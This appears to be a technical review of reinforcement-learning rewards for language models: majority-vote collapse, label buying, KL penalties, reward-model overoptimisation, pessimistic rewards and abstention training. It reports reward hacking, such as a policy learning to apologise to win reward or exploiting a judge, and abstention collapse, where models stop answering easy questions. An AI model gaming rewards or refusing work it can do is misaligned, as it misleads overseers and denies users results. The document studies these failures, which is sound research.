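reward = (1/n) · Σ log P(token | question and earlier tokens)

The reward is −0.11 if the model gave every token a probability of 0.9, and −0.69 if it gave every token a probability of 0.5.

A majority-vote reward uses agreement instead. The model answers the same question N times, and each answer gets

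reward = 1 if it matches the most common final answer, and 0 otherwise

The best-known method of this kind is TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning). It selects the most common answer, even if that answer has far less than half of the votes.

### The feedback loop

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what a majority-vote reward does to a single problem. Let p be the share of samples that give the most common answer, and β the strength of a KL penalty that holds the policy near its current state. If an update went all the way to the best policy for that reward, the new share would be

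p_new = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Suppose β = 1, and 60 percent of samples give one answer while 40 percent give another. The table shows three such updates, first for the case where the popular answer is wrong and the other is right, then for the reverse.

| Updates | Average reward | Accuracy if the majority is wrong | Accuracy if the majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 40% | 60% |
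| 1 | 0.80 | 20% | 80% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 8% | 92% |
| 3 | 0.97 | 3% | 97% |

Real updates move the policy in the same direction, but not as far. The reward is identical in the two cases, so a controller without labels cannot distinguish them. Once all the samples agree, GRPO's advantages are all zero, so the reward can no longer move the policy away from a wrong answer.

When a model's most likely answer is wrong, taking more samples makes a majority vote more likely to pick it. If each sample has a 60 percent chance of giving that wrong answer, a vote among nine picks it 73 percent of the time, and a vote among 101 picks it about 98 percent of the time. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate cases where the vote misses the model's most likely answer from cases where that answer is itself wrong. Extra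 samples reduce the first kind of error but can't correct the second.

### Sharpening

He et al. prove that repeated majority-vote training drives the share of the initially most common answer towards 100 percent. They call this sharpening, because it makes the model's initial preferences more extreme. The proof assumes that the most common answer never changes and every update raises its share by a meaningful amount.

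They checked both assumptions on four maths problems, with 1,024 samples per step. The winning answers started with 7 to 15 percent of the samples and had at least 98.5 percent after 50 steps. But their ordinary runs used eight samples, in which an answer with a 13 percent share appears about once, so the winner could easily change from one step to the next. The proof also treats each problem separately, while in practice all problems share one set of parameters.

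In another test, He and colleagues trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, using the average log-probability as the reward. The model's preferred answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more confident in the answer it already preferred.

### Rise and fall

On about 17,000 maths problems, majority-vote training of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at first matched or beat training with true answers. Then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. He and colleagues found a similar rise and fall with four certainty rewards, but the models failed in different ways:

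- Multiplying the token probabilities led to very short answers, since each extra token lowers the product.
- Two rewards based on average certainty per token led to repetition, since repeated text is easy to predict.
- Majority voting declined more slowly, as did self-certainty, which measures how far the model's predictions are from treating all tokens as equally likely.

He and colleagues describe the pattern as universal, but self-certainty was a partial exception in their own tests. It stayed stable whatever the number of rollouts, though it also brought little improvement. Majority voting collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data, even with the most stable settings they could find.

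*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) reports a collapse in a majority-vote run on the same Qwen3 model. The average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while accuracy fell from 44.0 to 2.4 percent. By the end, the model answered "1" to almost every question. That was the correct answer to about 2.4 percent of the questions, which accounts for all of the remaining accuracy.

He and colleagues conclude that a model's initial knowledge, rather than engineering choices, determines when it collapses. Their results support only part of this. The choice of model mattered a great deal. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters collapsed by step 40 and a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion by step 200, while a version of the Qwen model extensively fine-tuned on worked solutions stayed stable throughout. Larger models in the same family tended to collapse sooner.

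The training settings also affected how soon the model collapsed. With 32 rollouts per question, the Qwen3 model collapsed within 180 steps, and with 16 it collapsed after about 220. With eight or fewer, it did not collapse during a full pass through the data. Splitting each batch of 64 questions into 64 separate updates made the model collapse within 20 steps, partly because later updates relied on votes from an older version of the policy. But those 20 steps contain 1,280 updates, so the model had also trained much more per step. Adding a KL penalty delayed collapse by only about 40 steps.

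### Where wrong votes do little harm

Small datasets often avoided collapse. He and colleagues trained the Qwen3 model for 600 steps on between 32 and 16,384 problems. Runs with 128 problems or fewer stayed stable, and runs with 512 or more collapsed. The policy also moved only about half as far from its starting point with 32 problems as with 512. He and colleagues suggest that, on small datasets, the model memorises a few answers without changing its general behaviour.

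The next experiment trained the model on 32 problems on which its vote was almost always wrong. After 100 steps, none of the votes matched the true answers, yet accuracy improved on two separate sets of competition problems. In a smaller test, training on single problems with mostly wrong answers led the model to solve two problems it had not trained on. That test was favourable because the model's answers to both problems had already changed from wrong to right when it trained on them directly.

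Sharpening the model's answers to each problem separately cannot explain such gains. It also cannot explain why a 7-billion-parameter model trained with TTRL on 30 competition problems averaged 68.1 percent with single answers, when a vote among 1,024 answers from the original model had scored 50.8 percent. Something the model learned on one problem must have helped it with others.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer an explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. Each update combines gradients from many questions, and in their measurements a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1 percent of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong vote therefore does little harm by itself. The damage depends on whether errors on different questions push the parameters in the same direction.

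To test this, Wilson and colleagues flipped some of the true rewards, either at random or according to answer length, and compared the resulting updates with the correct one. On their scale, 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated and −1 means opposite. Flipping about 20 percent at random gave a score of 1.01 (sampling error can push it slightly above 1). Flipping the same share according to answer length gave 0.29, and flipping 31 percent that way gave −0.13. Majority voting scored 0.997, so its errors behaved like random noise.

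These measurements cover only the first 20 steps of training, and training on true answers still produced a better model. On a set of 500 maths problems, majority-vote training raised the accuracy of single answers by 23.7 points, close to the 26.2 points gained with true answers. But it raised the accuracy of a vote among 64 answers only from 74.7 to 77.2 percent, compared with 84.5 percent after training on true answers. The errors also built up slightly faster than random noise would. The run in which the model ended up answering "1" to everything is an extreme case of errors that all push the same way.

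A small dataset is not enough to prevent collapse if the model starts with very low accuracy. Wang, Wang and colleagues tested four confidence-based methods on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a maths competition. All four methods collapsed on two models with starting accuracies of 0.8 and 0.3 percent.

### The Model Collapse Step

Some models train longer than others before they collapse, so He and colleagues use the time to collapse as a test of which model to train, one that takes little compute. They measure this time by the Model Collapse Step, the training step at which fewer than 1 percent of majority-vote rewards agree with the true rewards. They measured it for seven models and compared it with each model's gain on 30 competition problems after ordinary reinforcement learning with true answers.

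Models that took longer to collapse gained more. The Model Collapse Step predicted these gains better than a common alternative, which compares a model's success in 256 attempts with its success in one. With settings that speed up collapse, the test used 1.19 billion tokens for all seven models, while the full training runs used 5.6 times as many.

He et al. plot the relationship for only seven models and give no correlation coefficient. Three of the models collapsed between steps 14 and 22, and the other four between steps 112 and 195. The gap between these two groups could account for most of a strong overall relationship, even if the test is little help in choosing between models within either group.

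Finding the step where agreement falls below 1 percent requires true labels for at least a sample of questions, because agreement is measured by comparing each reward with the true one. The paper describes the test as needing no true labels, but that applies only to the training. By that step, it is far too late to save the run.

### Buying true labels

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, tested whether wrong votes cause the collapse. They compared ordinary majority-vote training with a version that masked wrong votes by giving those questions zero weight. The ordinary runs improved and then deteriorated, with the votes becoming less accurate before performance fell sharply. Training with the wrong votes masked stayed stable. This identifies wrong votes as the cause, but masking them is not a practical remedy because it requires knowing the true answer to every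 question.

They therefore looked for the questions where a true label would help most. Their measure, the Corrective Advantage Gap, is the distance between the advantages under the true answer and those under the vote:

gap = √( Σ (true advantage − voted advantage)² )

With eight answers per question, the gap depends on how the votes fall:

| Eight sampled answers | Gap |
|---|---|
| The vote is right | 0 |
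| All eight give the same wrong answer | 0 |
| Two agree on a wrong answer, none is right | 2.83 |
| Two agree on a wrong answer, one is right | 4.41 |
| Five agree on a wrong answer, three are right | 5.66 |

The measure favours questions where the right answer appears among the model's answers but is not the most common. It gives no priority to questions where every answer is the same wrong one, because all the advantages would be zero with or without the label. Labels therefore have to arrive before the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

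The gap can't be calculated without the label, so CARE, a method from Wang, Lu and colleagues, predicts it. CARE trains two small classifiers on the labels bought so far, with the spread of the votes, the lengths of the answers and the model's internal activations as inputs. The first classifier estimates the chance that each vote is right. CARE keeps the votes with the highest estimates, usually a quarter of the batch, and multiplies their advantages by those estimates. The second classifier predicts the gap for the remaining questions. CARE buys labels for those with the largest predicted gaps, up to the budget, and skips the rest.

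With a budget of 20 percent and a quarter of the votes kept, CARE skips more than half of the questions. The table shows average accuracy on six sets of maths problems for three Qwen3 models.

| Training signal | 1.7B (%) | 4B (%) | 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 14.9 | 14.7 | 25.4 |
| Votes only (TTRL) | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| Votes, with 20% true labels chosen at random | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
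| Votes, with 20% true labels chosen by actual gap | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| CARE with 20% true labels | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| True labels for every question | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Random labels barely helped, because most of the wrong votes stayed in training. CARE even beat the version given the actual gaps, which also kept all the remaining votes. Much of CARE's advantage therefore seems to come from skipping doubtful questions. The simpler labelling methods generally did better when trained on the bought labels alone, which supports this explanation.

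The differences were much larger on logic puzzles, where the 4-billion-parameter model scored 26.3 percent with votes only, 85.3 percent with CARE and 90.2 percent with all the labels. Raising the budget to 40 percent let the smallest model do as well on maths as it did with all the labels.

A 20 percent budget still requires about 3,500 labels for each pass through the training set. Wang, Lu and colleagues also adjusted the share of trusted votes for different models and tasks. CARE always keeps that share, even if the classifier rates no vote highly, so its fallback depends on the classifier giving poor votes a low weight.

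### Choosing a fallback

Stopping early can preserve the initial gains, but the reward can't be used to decide when to stop, because it keeps rising after accuracy starts to fall. The most direct signal is a drop in accuracy on a small set of questions with gold labels, though the set must be large enough to detect the drop. Some warning signs need no labels, such as the same answer appearing for unrelated questions, or answers becoming very short or repetitive. If these appear, the run should return to a checkpoint from before they began.

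Accuracy can fall sharply if training continues past its peak. Wang, Wang and colleagues report results from each run's final checkpoint rather than its best. For one 1.5-billion-parameter model, TTRL raised accuracy on a standard set of 500 maths problems from 50.7 to 62.3 percent, but accuracy on 1,351 other maths questions fell from 39.5 to 10.9 percent. A stopping rule tuned on one dataset may therefore fail on another.

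Wang, Wang and colleagues' own method tends to make smaller updates when the winning answer has a smaller share of the votes. It matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 comparisons, though two of those were ties in which every method collapsed. Smaller updates protect against an uninformative vote but not a misleading one, because a wrong answer with a large share of the votes looks reliable. According to *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most methods also don't account for how the votes get worse during training. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes a method called TTRL-Guard that intervenes when correct answers start to disappear from the votes, before a wrong majority becomes established.

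An engineer who cares about a small, known set of problems can limit the dataset before training. The results above suggest keeping it to about 100 problems and first checking that the model can solve at least some of them. Buying labels suits larger datasets, where a label is worth buying if the vote on a question is doubtful but some of the samples may be right. If the budget runs out, skipping doubtful questions is safer than trusting the votes on them.

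An external check, such as running a program against tests, is the strongest option where one exists. A study by He and colleagues tried a weaker form on Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression equal to a given number. The model judged its own expressions, which is easier than finding them. The judgements became less accurate around step 200 as the policy learned to exploit them, then recovered, and the share of correct solutions kept rising. But the 1.7-billion-parameter base model succeeded with only one of two sets of checking instructions, while a version trained to follow instructions succeeded with both. Countdown doesn't require the model's judgement, because a short program can check the arithmetic exactly.

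## Learned reward models and the pull back to a reference policy

Many tasks, such as writing a story or giving advice, have no answer key and no program that can check the result. For these, engineers usually train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then use reinforcement learning to train a policy to score well on it. The reward model learns from a limited set of answers, but the policy keeps producing new ones, and training tends to reinforce those that the reward model overrates. The KL penalty limits the damage by pulling the policy back towards the reference policy, which is the default.

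### The best policy under a KL penalty

For each question, training tries to maximise

average reward − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

where π is the new policy, π_ref is the reference policy and β sets the strength of the pull. The KL divergence is an average log ratio of probabilities over the new policy's answers, so if r(y) is the reward for answer y, the two terms combine into

−β · average of log[ π(y) / (π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β)) ]

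The denominator is not yet a probability distribution, but dividing it by its total over all answers, Z, makes it one:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective is then β · log Z − β · KL(π‖π*). Z does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero when π = π* and positive otherwise, so the best policy is π*.

Suppose the reference policy gives each of two answers a probability of 50 percent, and one has a reward 1 higher than the other. With β = 0.5, the higher-reward answer becomes about 7.4 (e²) times as likely as the other, so its probability rises to 88 percent. With β = 2, its probability rises to only 62 percent.

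If every answer gets the same reward, the factor e^(r/β) is the same for all of them and cancels out, so the best policy is exactly the reference policy. This fallback therefore works without anyone having to notice that the reward carries no information.

### What random scores do

Noisy scores do not cancel out in this way. Suppose there are many possible answers, all equally good, and the reward model adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to each score. The best policy then favours answers with lucky scores. Its average score rises by s²/β, its true quality stays the same, and its divergence from the reference policy is

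KL = s² / (2β²)

If s equals β, the policy moves by 0.5 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) with no expected gain in true quality. Drawing three or four answers, scoring them at random and keeping the highest scorer would move it about as far. With a perfect reward model, the same 0.5 nats could raise true quality by one standard deviation.

The wasted movement shrinks quickly as the noise falls, from 4.5 nats when s is three times β to 0.005 nats when s is a tenth of β. The fallback is therefore smooth if β is large compared with the noise. GRPO undermines this protection because dividing by the spread of each group's rewards magnifies even tiny noise.

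Multiplying the scores by a weight below 1 has the same effect as raising β. If true quality has variance T and the noise has variance S, the best weight for this objective is T/(T + S), the reliability weight derived earlier.

### Overoptimisation

Independent noise in the reward moves the policy without improving it, but a consistent error can do more harm because the policy can learn to exploit it. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to apologies. The policy kept apologising to collect the reward, and training collapsed.

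Overoptimisation is the general pattern in which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements. Human judgements would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people and supplied the "gold" score. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimised against those either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. With d = √KL, the gold score followed

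best-of-n: d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b·log d)

where a reflects the early gains and b the growing harm from errors. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from results with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results with n up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data raised the gold scores, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

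Gao and colleagues also show that independent Gaussian noise cannot explain the fall, because with such noise the expected gold score rises by T/(T + S) for every point of reward-model score. Some errors are harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them correctly. An imperfect reward model therefore doesn't always produce a rise followed by a fall.

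Overoptimisation can also occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula fits methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs.

### Recent measurements

Many newer reward models are language models that compare two answers and pick the better one. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested such judges on story writing. A judge with 32 billion parameters, trained on Reddit votes, supplied the gold ratings. Smaller judges learned from its choices and then trained policies with online DPO, which repeatedly draws two answers from the policy and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other.

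In one run, both the judge and the policy had 4 billion parameters. The policy's gold rating peaked at 803 around step 320 and had fallen to 501 by step 460, below the 542 of a policy trained with an off-the-shelf judge. These are Elo ratings, as in chess. On the usual scale, a drop of 302 points means the gold judge would prefer the earlier policy's story about 85 percent of the time.

A judge's accuracy on a fixed test did not reliably predict its usefulness in training. A version that agreed with the gold judge 79.2 percent of the time trained a better policy than a later version that agreed 82.3 percent. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate than those that answered at once, but training with them produced a lower peak gold rating in seven of eight comparisons. The two types of judge were trained differently, so reasoning may not be the cause.

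The gold judge is itself a proxy for human readers. It agreed with Reddit votes on 79 percent of held-out pairs of human-written stories. In one setting, when a policy's gold rating was at its peak, 94 percent of its stories opened with the same line, which suggests that the policy may have exploited a preference of the gold judge as well.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) found overoptimisation with rewards based on written lists of criteria. On a medical task, the gold score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the training score rose to 72 percent. On a science task, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

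One response is to retrain the reward model on fresh human feedback as the policy changes. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows overoptimisation, but each round helps less than the one before.

### How far to let the policy move

A KL penalty may do little more than stop training early. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it made the gold score level off sooner, but at any given KL divergence the score was no higher than without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on training settings.

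A strong pull can also prevent most of the possible improvement. At β = 0.1, Raychev and colleagues found that the policy hardly moved and its gold rating peaked at 357. When they weakened the pull to β = 0.002, the peak rose to 1,122. But these runs lasted only 260 steps, so they don't show that a weak pull is safe in a longer run. In the run described above, which used a different type of judge, the policy started to decline only after step 320.

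The amount of preference data offers one guide to the right distance. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified model the gain in true quality is at most

σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality across answers, K is the largest KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of possible answers that suit a given question. The policy can move only as far towards good answers as K allows, and M limits how well anyone can know which answers those are. Once K exceeds the logarithm, increasing it further no longer raises the limit but gives the policy more room to exploit errors.

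With p = 1, a 500-fold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, raises the useful KL budget from about 7.1 to 13.3 nats, which is less than double. The limit on the gain rises by only 37 percent.

Aouad and colleagues tested how gain depends on data over this range, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller reward models. The square root of log M explained 95 to 99 percent of the variation in peak gold scores, though log M fitted almost as well. They selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model rather than training a policy, so the rule still needs to be tested in reinforcement learning.

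A small reported KL divergence may also be misleading. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal questions and measured its accuracy on 84 held-out examples. Between steps 15 and 45, accuracy fell from 50 to 33 percent as the reward rose, while the reported KL divergence reached about 0.007. This doesn't necessarily show that a tiny movement can be dangerous, because a general inequality limits the change in the accuracy of sampled answers to √(KL/2). At a divergence of 0.007 per answer, that limit is 6 percentage points, and the measured fall was 17.

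Chance may explain part of the larger fall, but the reported figure could also be an average per token, which would add up to about 2 nats over a 300-token answer. An engineer who relies on a KL limit needs to know whether the training program reports the average per token or the total over the answer.

### Heavy-tailed errors

A KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential as their size grows.

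If the probability of an error larger than t is 1/t², an error above one million occurs in one answer in a trillion. A policy that produces such an answer once in every 100,000 raises its average score by at least 10, but its KL divergence from the reference policy is only about 0.00015 nats. If the errors were Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average score by 10 would take 50 nats.

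In the other 99,999 cases, the policy can behave just like the reference policy, so it gets a very high average score without being any better. A stronger penalty does not solve the problem, because with a heavy-tailed reward the total Z in the formula for the best policy is infinite at every value of β, so no best policy exists.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty can raise true quality as far as desired if quality has no upper limit and the reward model's errors are independent of it and light-tailed, as Gaussian errors are. They doubt that the errors of real reward models are independent of quality.

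Most tests of two open reward models, run on tens of thousands of random or model-written texts, pointed to light-tailed rewards, and one was ambiguous. The models were also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one in 1 percent of answers would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, while increasing divergence from the reference policy by 13.35 nats. Heavy tails therefore seem an unlikely cause of overoptimisation in these models, but other sources of reward could have them. Capping the reward prevents overoptimisation caused by heavy tails.

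### Pessimistic rewards

A KL penalty applies the same coefficient β to every answer, however uncertain the reward model's score is. Pessimistic methods instead lower scores that are uncertain. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives several such methods from one formula.

They start with a reward model that gives a probability distribution over possible rewards for each answer. An imaginary adversary can shift this distribution towards low rewards, but pays β times the KL divergence of the shift. The worst result the adversary can achieve, including that payment, is the effective reward:

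effective reward = −β · log( average of e^(−r/β) )

The derivation is the same as for the best policy, with the sign of the reward reversed. If β is very large, the adversary can change almost nothing, and the effective reward is the mean. As β approaches zero, it becomes the lowest possible reward, which is worst-case scoring. For a Gaussian distribution it is exactly

mean − variance / (2β)

which is variance-penalised scoring. Hahami and colleagues use the same β here as in the KL penalty for simplicity, but the two could differ.

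With β = 0.5, the penalty equals the variance. An answer with mean reward 2 and variance 2 scores 0, while an answer with mean reward 1 and variance 0.2 scores 0.8. If the reference policy gives them equal probability, a policy that uses the means chooses the first answer 88 percent of the time, and a pessimistic policy chooses it 17 percent of the time.

That caution helps if the first answer's high mean is a mistake. But if both means are right, the pessimistic policy's average true reward is 1.17, compared with 1.88 for the policy that uses the means and 1.5 for the reference policy. Pessimism based on a false estimate of uncertainty can therefore do worse than the reference policy.

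Engineers often estimate uncertainty with an ensemble, a group of reward models trained separately. Suppose eight of ten models score an answer 3 and the other two score it 0. The mean is 2.4, the variance is 1.44 and the lowest score is 0.

| β | Exact effective reward | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.24 | 2.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | −1.20 |

At β = 0.2, the Gaussian formula gives a score below that of every model in the ensemble. Hahami and colleagues note this danger but still recommend the formula as the standard choice for small ensembles, which provide little information about the distribution beyond its mean and variance. Even the variance estimate is rough, with a typical error of about 71 percent for five models.

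### Where pessimism has no effect

If every answer has the same variance, the penalty subtracts the same amount from every score and cancels out, just as a constant reward does. In the earlier example with noise of standard deviation β, the policy would still move 0.5 nats from the reference with no benefit. Shrinking the scores or raising β would reduce that movement.

Pessimism helps when some answers are more uncertain than others and the estimates show which ones. More uncertain answers get lucky high scores more often, so a policy gives them too much weight as a group. If their noise has standard deviation β and the other answers have none, the policy overweights them by a factor of e^0.5, or about 1.65. Subtracting the noise variance divided by 2β from each score removes this excess exactly.

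An ensemble cannot reveal an error that all its members share. If people tended to choose longer answers when labelling the data, every member may overrate length, and their agreement would look like certainty. Suppose each member's error has a variance of 1, and the errors of any two members have a correlation of 0.8. The variance between members would be only about 0.2, while the error in the average of five members would have a variance of 0.84, so a penalty based on the variance between members would be less than a quarter of what it should be.

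In earlier experiments, Eisenstein and colleagues found such shared failures. They also found that worst-case scoring can do worse than the plain mean if the ensemble is small or its members are too similar. Hahami and colleagues suggest this is because worst-case scoring discards every score except the lowest, but their paper contains no experiments.

Distance from familiar answers is another possible sign of uncertainty. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, argue that the usual KL penalty restricts the policy too much because it acts on every token. They train a reward model to keep only the information that predicts preferences, and penalise answers whose internal representations are far from those of the initial model's answers. They found that answers that exploited the reward model were outliers across four language models and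 15 datasets, and they prove that this penalty is also a form of pessimism. The penalty could have the same drawback, since an answer may be unusual because it is unusually good.

### Weighting each answer by its uncertainty

Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling (UARM) reduces the influence of uncertain scores on training. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model to predict many quantiles of the reward instead of one number. It then uses a held-out fifth of the training data to adjust the model's intervals so that about 90 percent of them contain the true reward. A wide interval indicates an uncertain score.

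UARM converts each width into a noise variance and subtracts the average noise variance from the variance of the group's scores. What remains is its estimate of the signal variance. Each answer's advantage is then

signal / (signal + noise) × (score − group mean) / √signal

where signal and noise are variances. If the estimated noise is as large as the group's whole variance, every advantage falls almost to zero. Plain GRPO would give such a group full-sized updates. Unlike a pessimistic penalty, the formula also shrinks the update when all answers are equally uncertain.

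The printed conversion from interval width to standard deviation seems to make the noise estimate too high. For a Gaussian distribution, a 90 percent interval is about 3.29 standard deviations wide, but Pan and colleagues divide the full width by 1.645. That doubles the estimated standard deviation and quadruples the estimated variance. UARM would then treat a group as pure noise even if the true signal variance were three times the noise variance, in which case the best reliability weight would be 0.75. Overestimating noise is safer than underestimating it, but it could make UARM ignore a good reward model.

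Pan and colleagues illustrate the method with four answers to a request for a brief tip. A good answer scores 8, while a long, repetitive one scores 20 and raises the group mean to 9. GRPO gives the good answer an advantage of −0.15 and the repetitive one 1.66. UARM would nearly remove the repetitive answer's advantage, but the good answer's would stay below zero because UARM still uses the ordinary mean of 9.

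The experiments test how well UARM identifies reliable scores. For each method, the table shows how much of the variation in true rewards its predictions explained on the half of the test answers where its confidence was highest.

| Dataset | No uncertainty estimate | Best rival | UARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 35.7% | 52.7% | 54.3% |
| UltraFeedback | 56.3% | 77.0% | 79.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 85.0% | 95.5% | 98.5% |

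UARM did best on all three datasets, though its lead over the best rival was small. Pan and colleagues say in the abstract that UARM reduces reward hacking (exploiting errors in the reward), but their reported experiments measure only reward prediction, not whether UARM trains a better policy or how much it reduces performance when the reward is reliable. The intervals may also become less accurate during training, because they are calibrated on the original data and the policy's answers can become very different from that data.

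### Discounting uncertain rewards

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, did train policies, but in simulated environments and not with language models. The method divides an action's estimated value by a number that grows with uncertainty:

score = estimated value / (1 + λ · uncertainty)

The uncertainty combines disagreement among five value estimates with disagreement among three simulated human annotators. The main tests used grids in which reaching the goal earns a reward of 10, each step subtracts 0.1 and trap squares add 4, although the agent is supposed to avoid them. On the largest grid, discounting cut trap visits over the last 100 episodes by 93.6 percent, from 4,289.5 to 274.

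The result depends partly on how Singha designed the uncertainty. One annotator's noise had a standard deviation of 1.0 on traps and 0.2 elsewhere, so disagreement helped mark the traps. The value estimates also helped. On the smallest grid, trap visits fell from 16.2 without discounting to 4 when discounting used only the value estimates, and to about zero when it also used disagreement.

An agent can avoid traps without completing the task. On the largest grid, the discounting agent's average reward was 1.23. Reaching the goal would earn at least 2, before counting any traps, even if it took all 80 steps, so the agent must often have failed to reach it. On the smallest grid, its true return of −4.0 equals the penalty for 40 steps without reaching the goal. But Singha also reports an observed return of 9.1, which is what a direct walk to the goal would earn, so the two figures are hard to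 reconcile.

The formula can also favour a worse and less certain action when values are negative. If λ times the uncertainty is 3, an estimated value of −4 becomes −1, which is higher than a value of −2 with no uncertainty. Singha's proof that uncertainty always lowers the score covers only positive values.

The paper calls performance under reliable rewards competitive but gives no table of results for that case. In a simulated walking task, the discounting agent's return stayed near 110 while other methods reached about 350. Singha attributes the higher returns to exploiting the simulator, and took the target of 110 from a separate policy trained to avoid jerky movements. If some of the higher return came from better walking, discounting lost that improvement too. Very strong discounting, with λ above 10, reduced exploration and lowered final returns. Training took two to three times as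 much compute as with a single value estimate.

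## Teaching a model when to fall back

In the methods so far, an engineer, a formula or a guard decides when training falls back. A model can also learn to fall back while it works on a task, for example by answering "I don't know", undoing its changes to a database or passing the task to another model. The training run itself continues as usual. The model has to learn from rewards when to fall back, whereas a guard that switches between a learned and a standard optimizer applies a fixed test.

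### A reward with three levels

*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward of 1 for success, c for falling back and 0 for an error, with c between 0 and 1. An attempt that succeeds with probability p has an average reward of p, so attempting has a higher average reward than falling back when p is above c.

Suppose a task has a 20 percent chance of success. An attempt then earns an average reward of 0.2, so the model should try if falling back earns c = 0.1 and fall back if it earns c = 0.4. An ordinary pass-fail reward sets c = 0, so even an attempt with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success earns a higher average reward than falling back.

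A learned controller faces the same choice as a language model that can fall back if the controller's reward is 1 for a change that helps, c for keeping the default and 0 for a change that does harm. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) uses a similar reward for a rule that recommends treatments. When the rule defers, its reward is the average result of a random choice plus a fixed bonus. Always falling back would make a controller safe but pointless and a language model useless.

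The comparison between p and c uses the model's current success rate, which training is supposed to raise. At c = 0.4, a model that succeeds 20 percent of the time early in training should fall back. But if it always falls back, it gets no practice and may never succeed often enough for trying to become the better choice.

### How training gets stuck

Suppose the policy falls back with probability f. Its average reward is f·c + (1 − f)·p. If a single parameter v sets f through f = 1/(1 + e^(−v)), the gradient is

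f · (1 − f) · (c − p)

The factor f(1 − f), where f is the probability of falling back, is 0.25 when f is 0.5 but only 0.001 when f is 0.999. Even if the policy could by then succeed 90 percent of the time, the gradient towards trying again would be 250 times weaker than when f was 0.5. In a group of 64 rollouts, there is also a 94 percent chance that all fall back and earn the same reward, which leaves nothing to learn from. Arora and colleagues prove more generally that as any one outcome becomes nearly certain, the gradient shrinks at least in proportion to the probability left for the others.

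They tested this on mazes with a small network. The goal was always reachable within 50 steps, and a much easier path led to a safe square, which counted as the fallback. Hitting a wall or running out of time counted as an error. The policy initially succeeded about 20 percent of the time and was trained with RLOO, which compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of the other rollouts.

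| Fallback reward c | Result of training |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | Almost no fallback, many errors |
| 0.2 | Some success, but it soon levels off and fallback dominates |
| 0.3 or more | Constant fallback, no success |

GRPO also collapsed to constant fallback at c = 0.4. Rewarding the policy for varied actions did not help either method.

The collapse can spread from hard questions to easy ones. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mix of both. Within ten steps, its median probability of answering a set of easy questions fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less, although it still got at least 94 percent of them right when forced to answer. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the probability stayed at 1.000.

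A KL penalty does not prevent this, because its gradient contains the same factor f(1 − f), so the pull towards the reference policy fades along with the reward signal. The average reward also rises during the collapse, since abstaining scores better than a wrong answer, so the reward curve looks like progress. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the policy took more than 6,000 steps to recover. Che and colleagues chose a mixture on which answering everything loses reward on average, and their model had to choose between answering and abstaining in its first token, before any reasoning.

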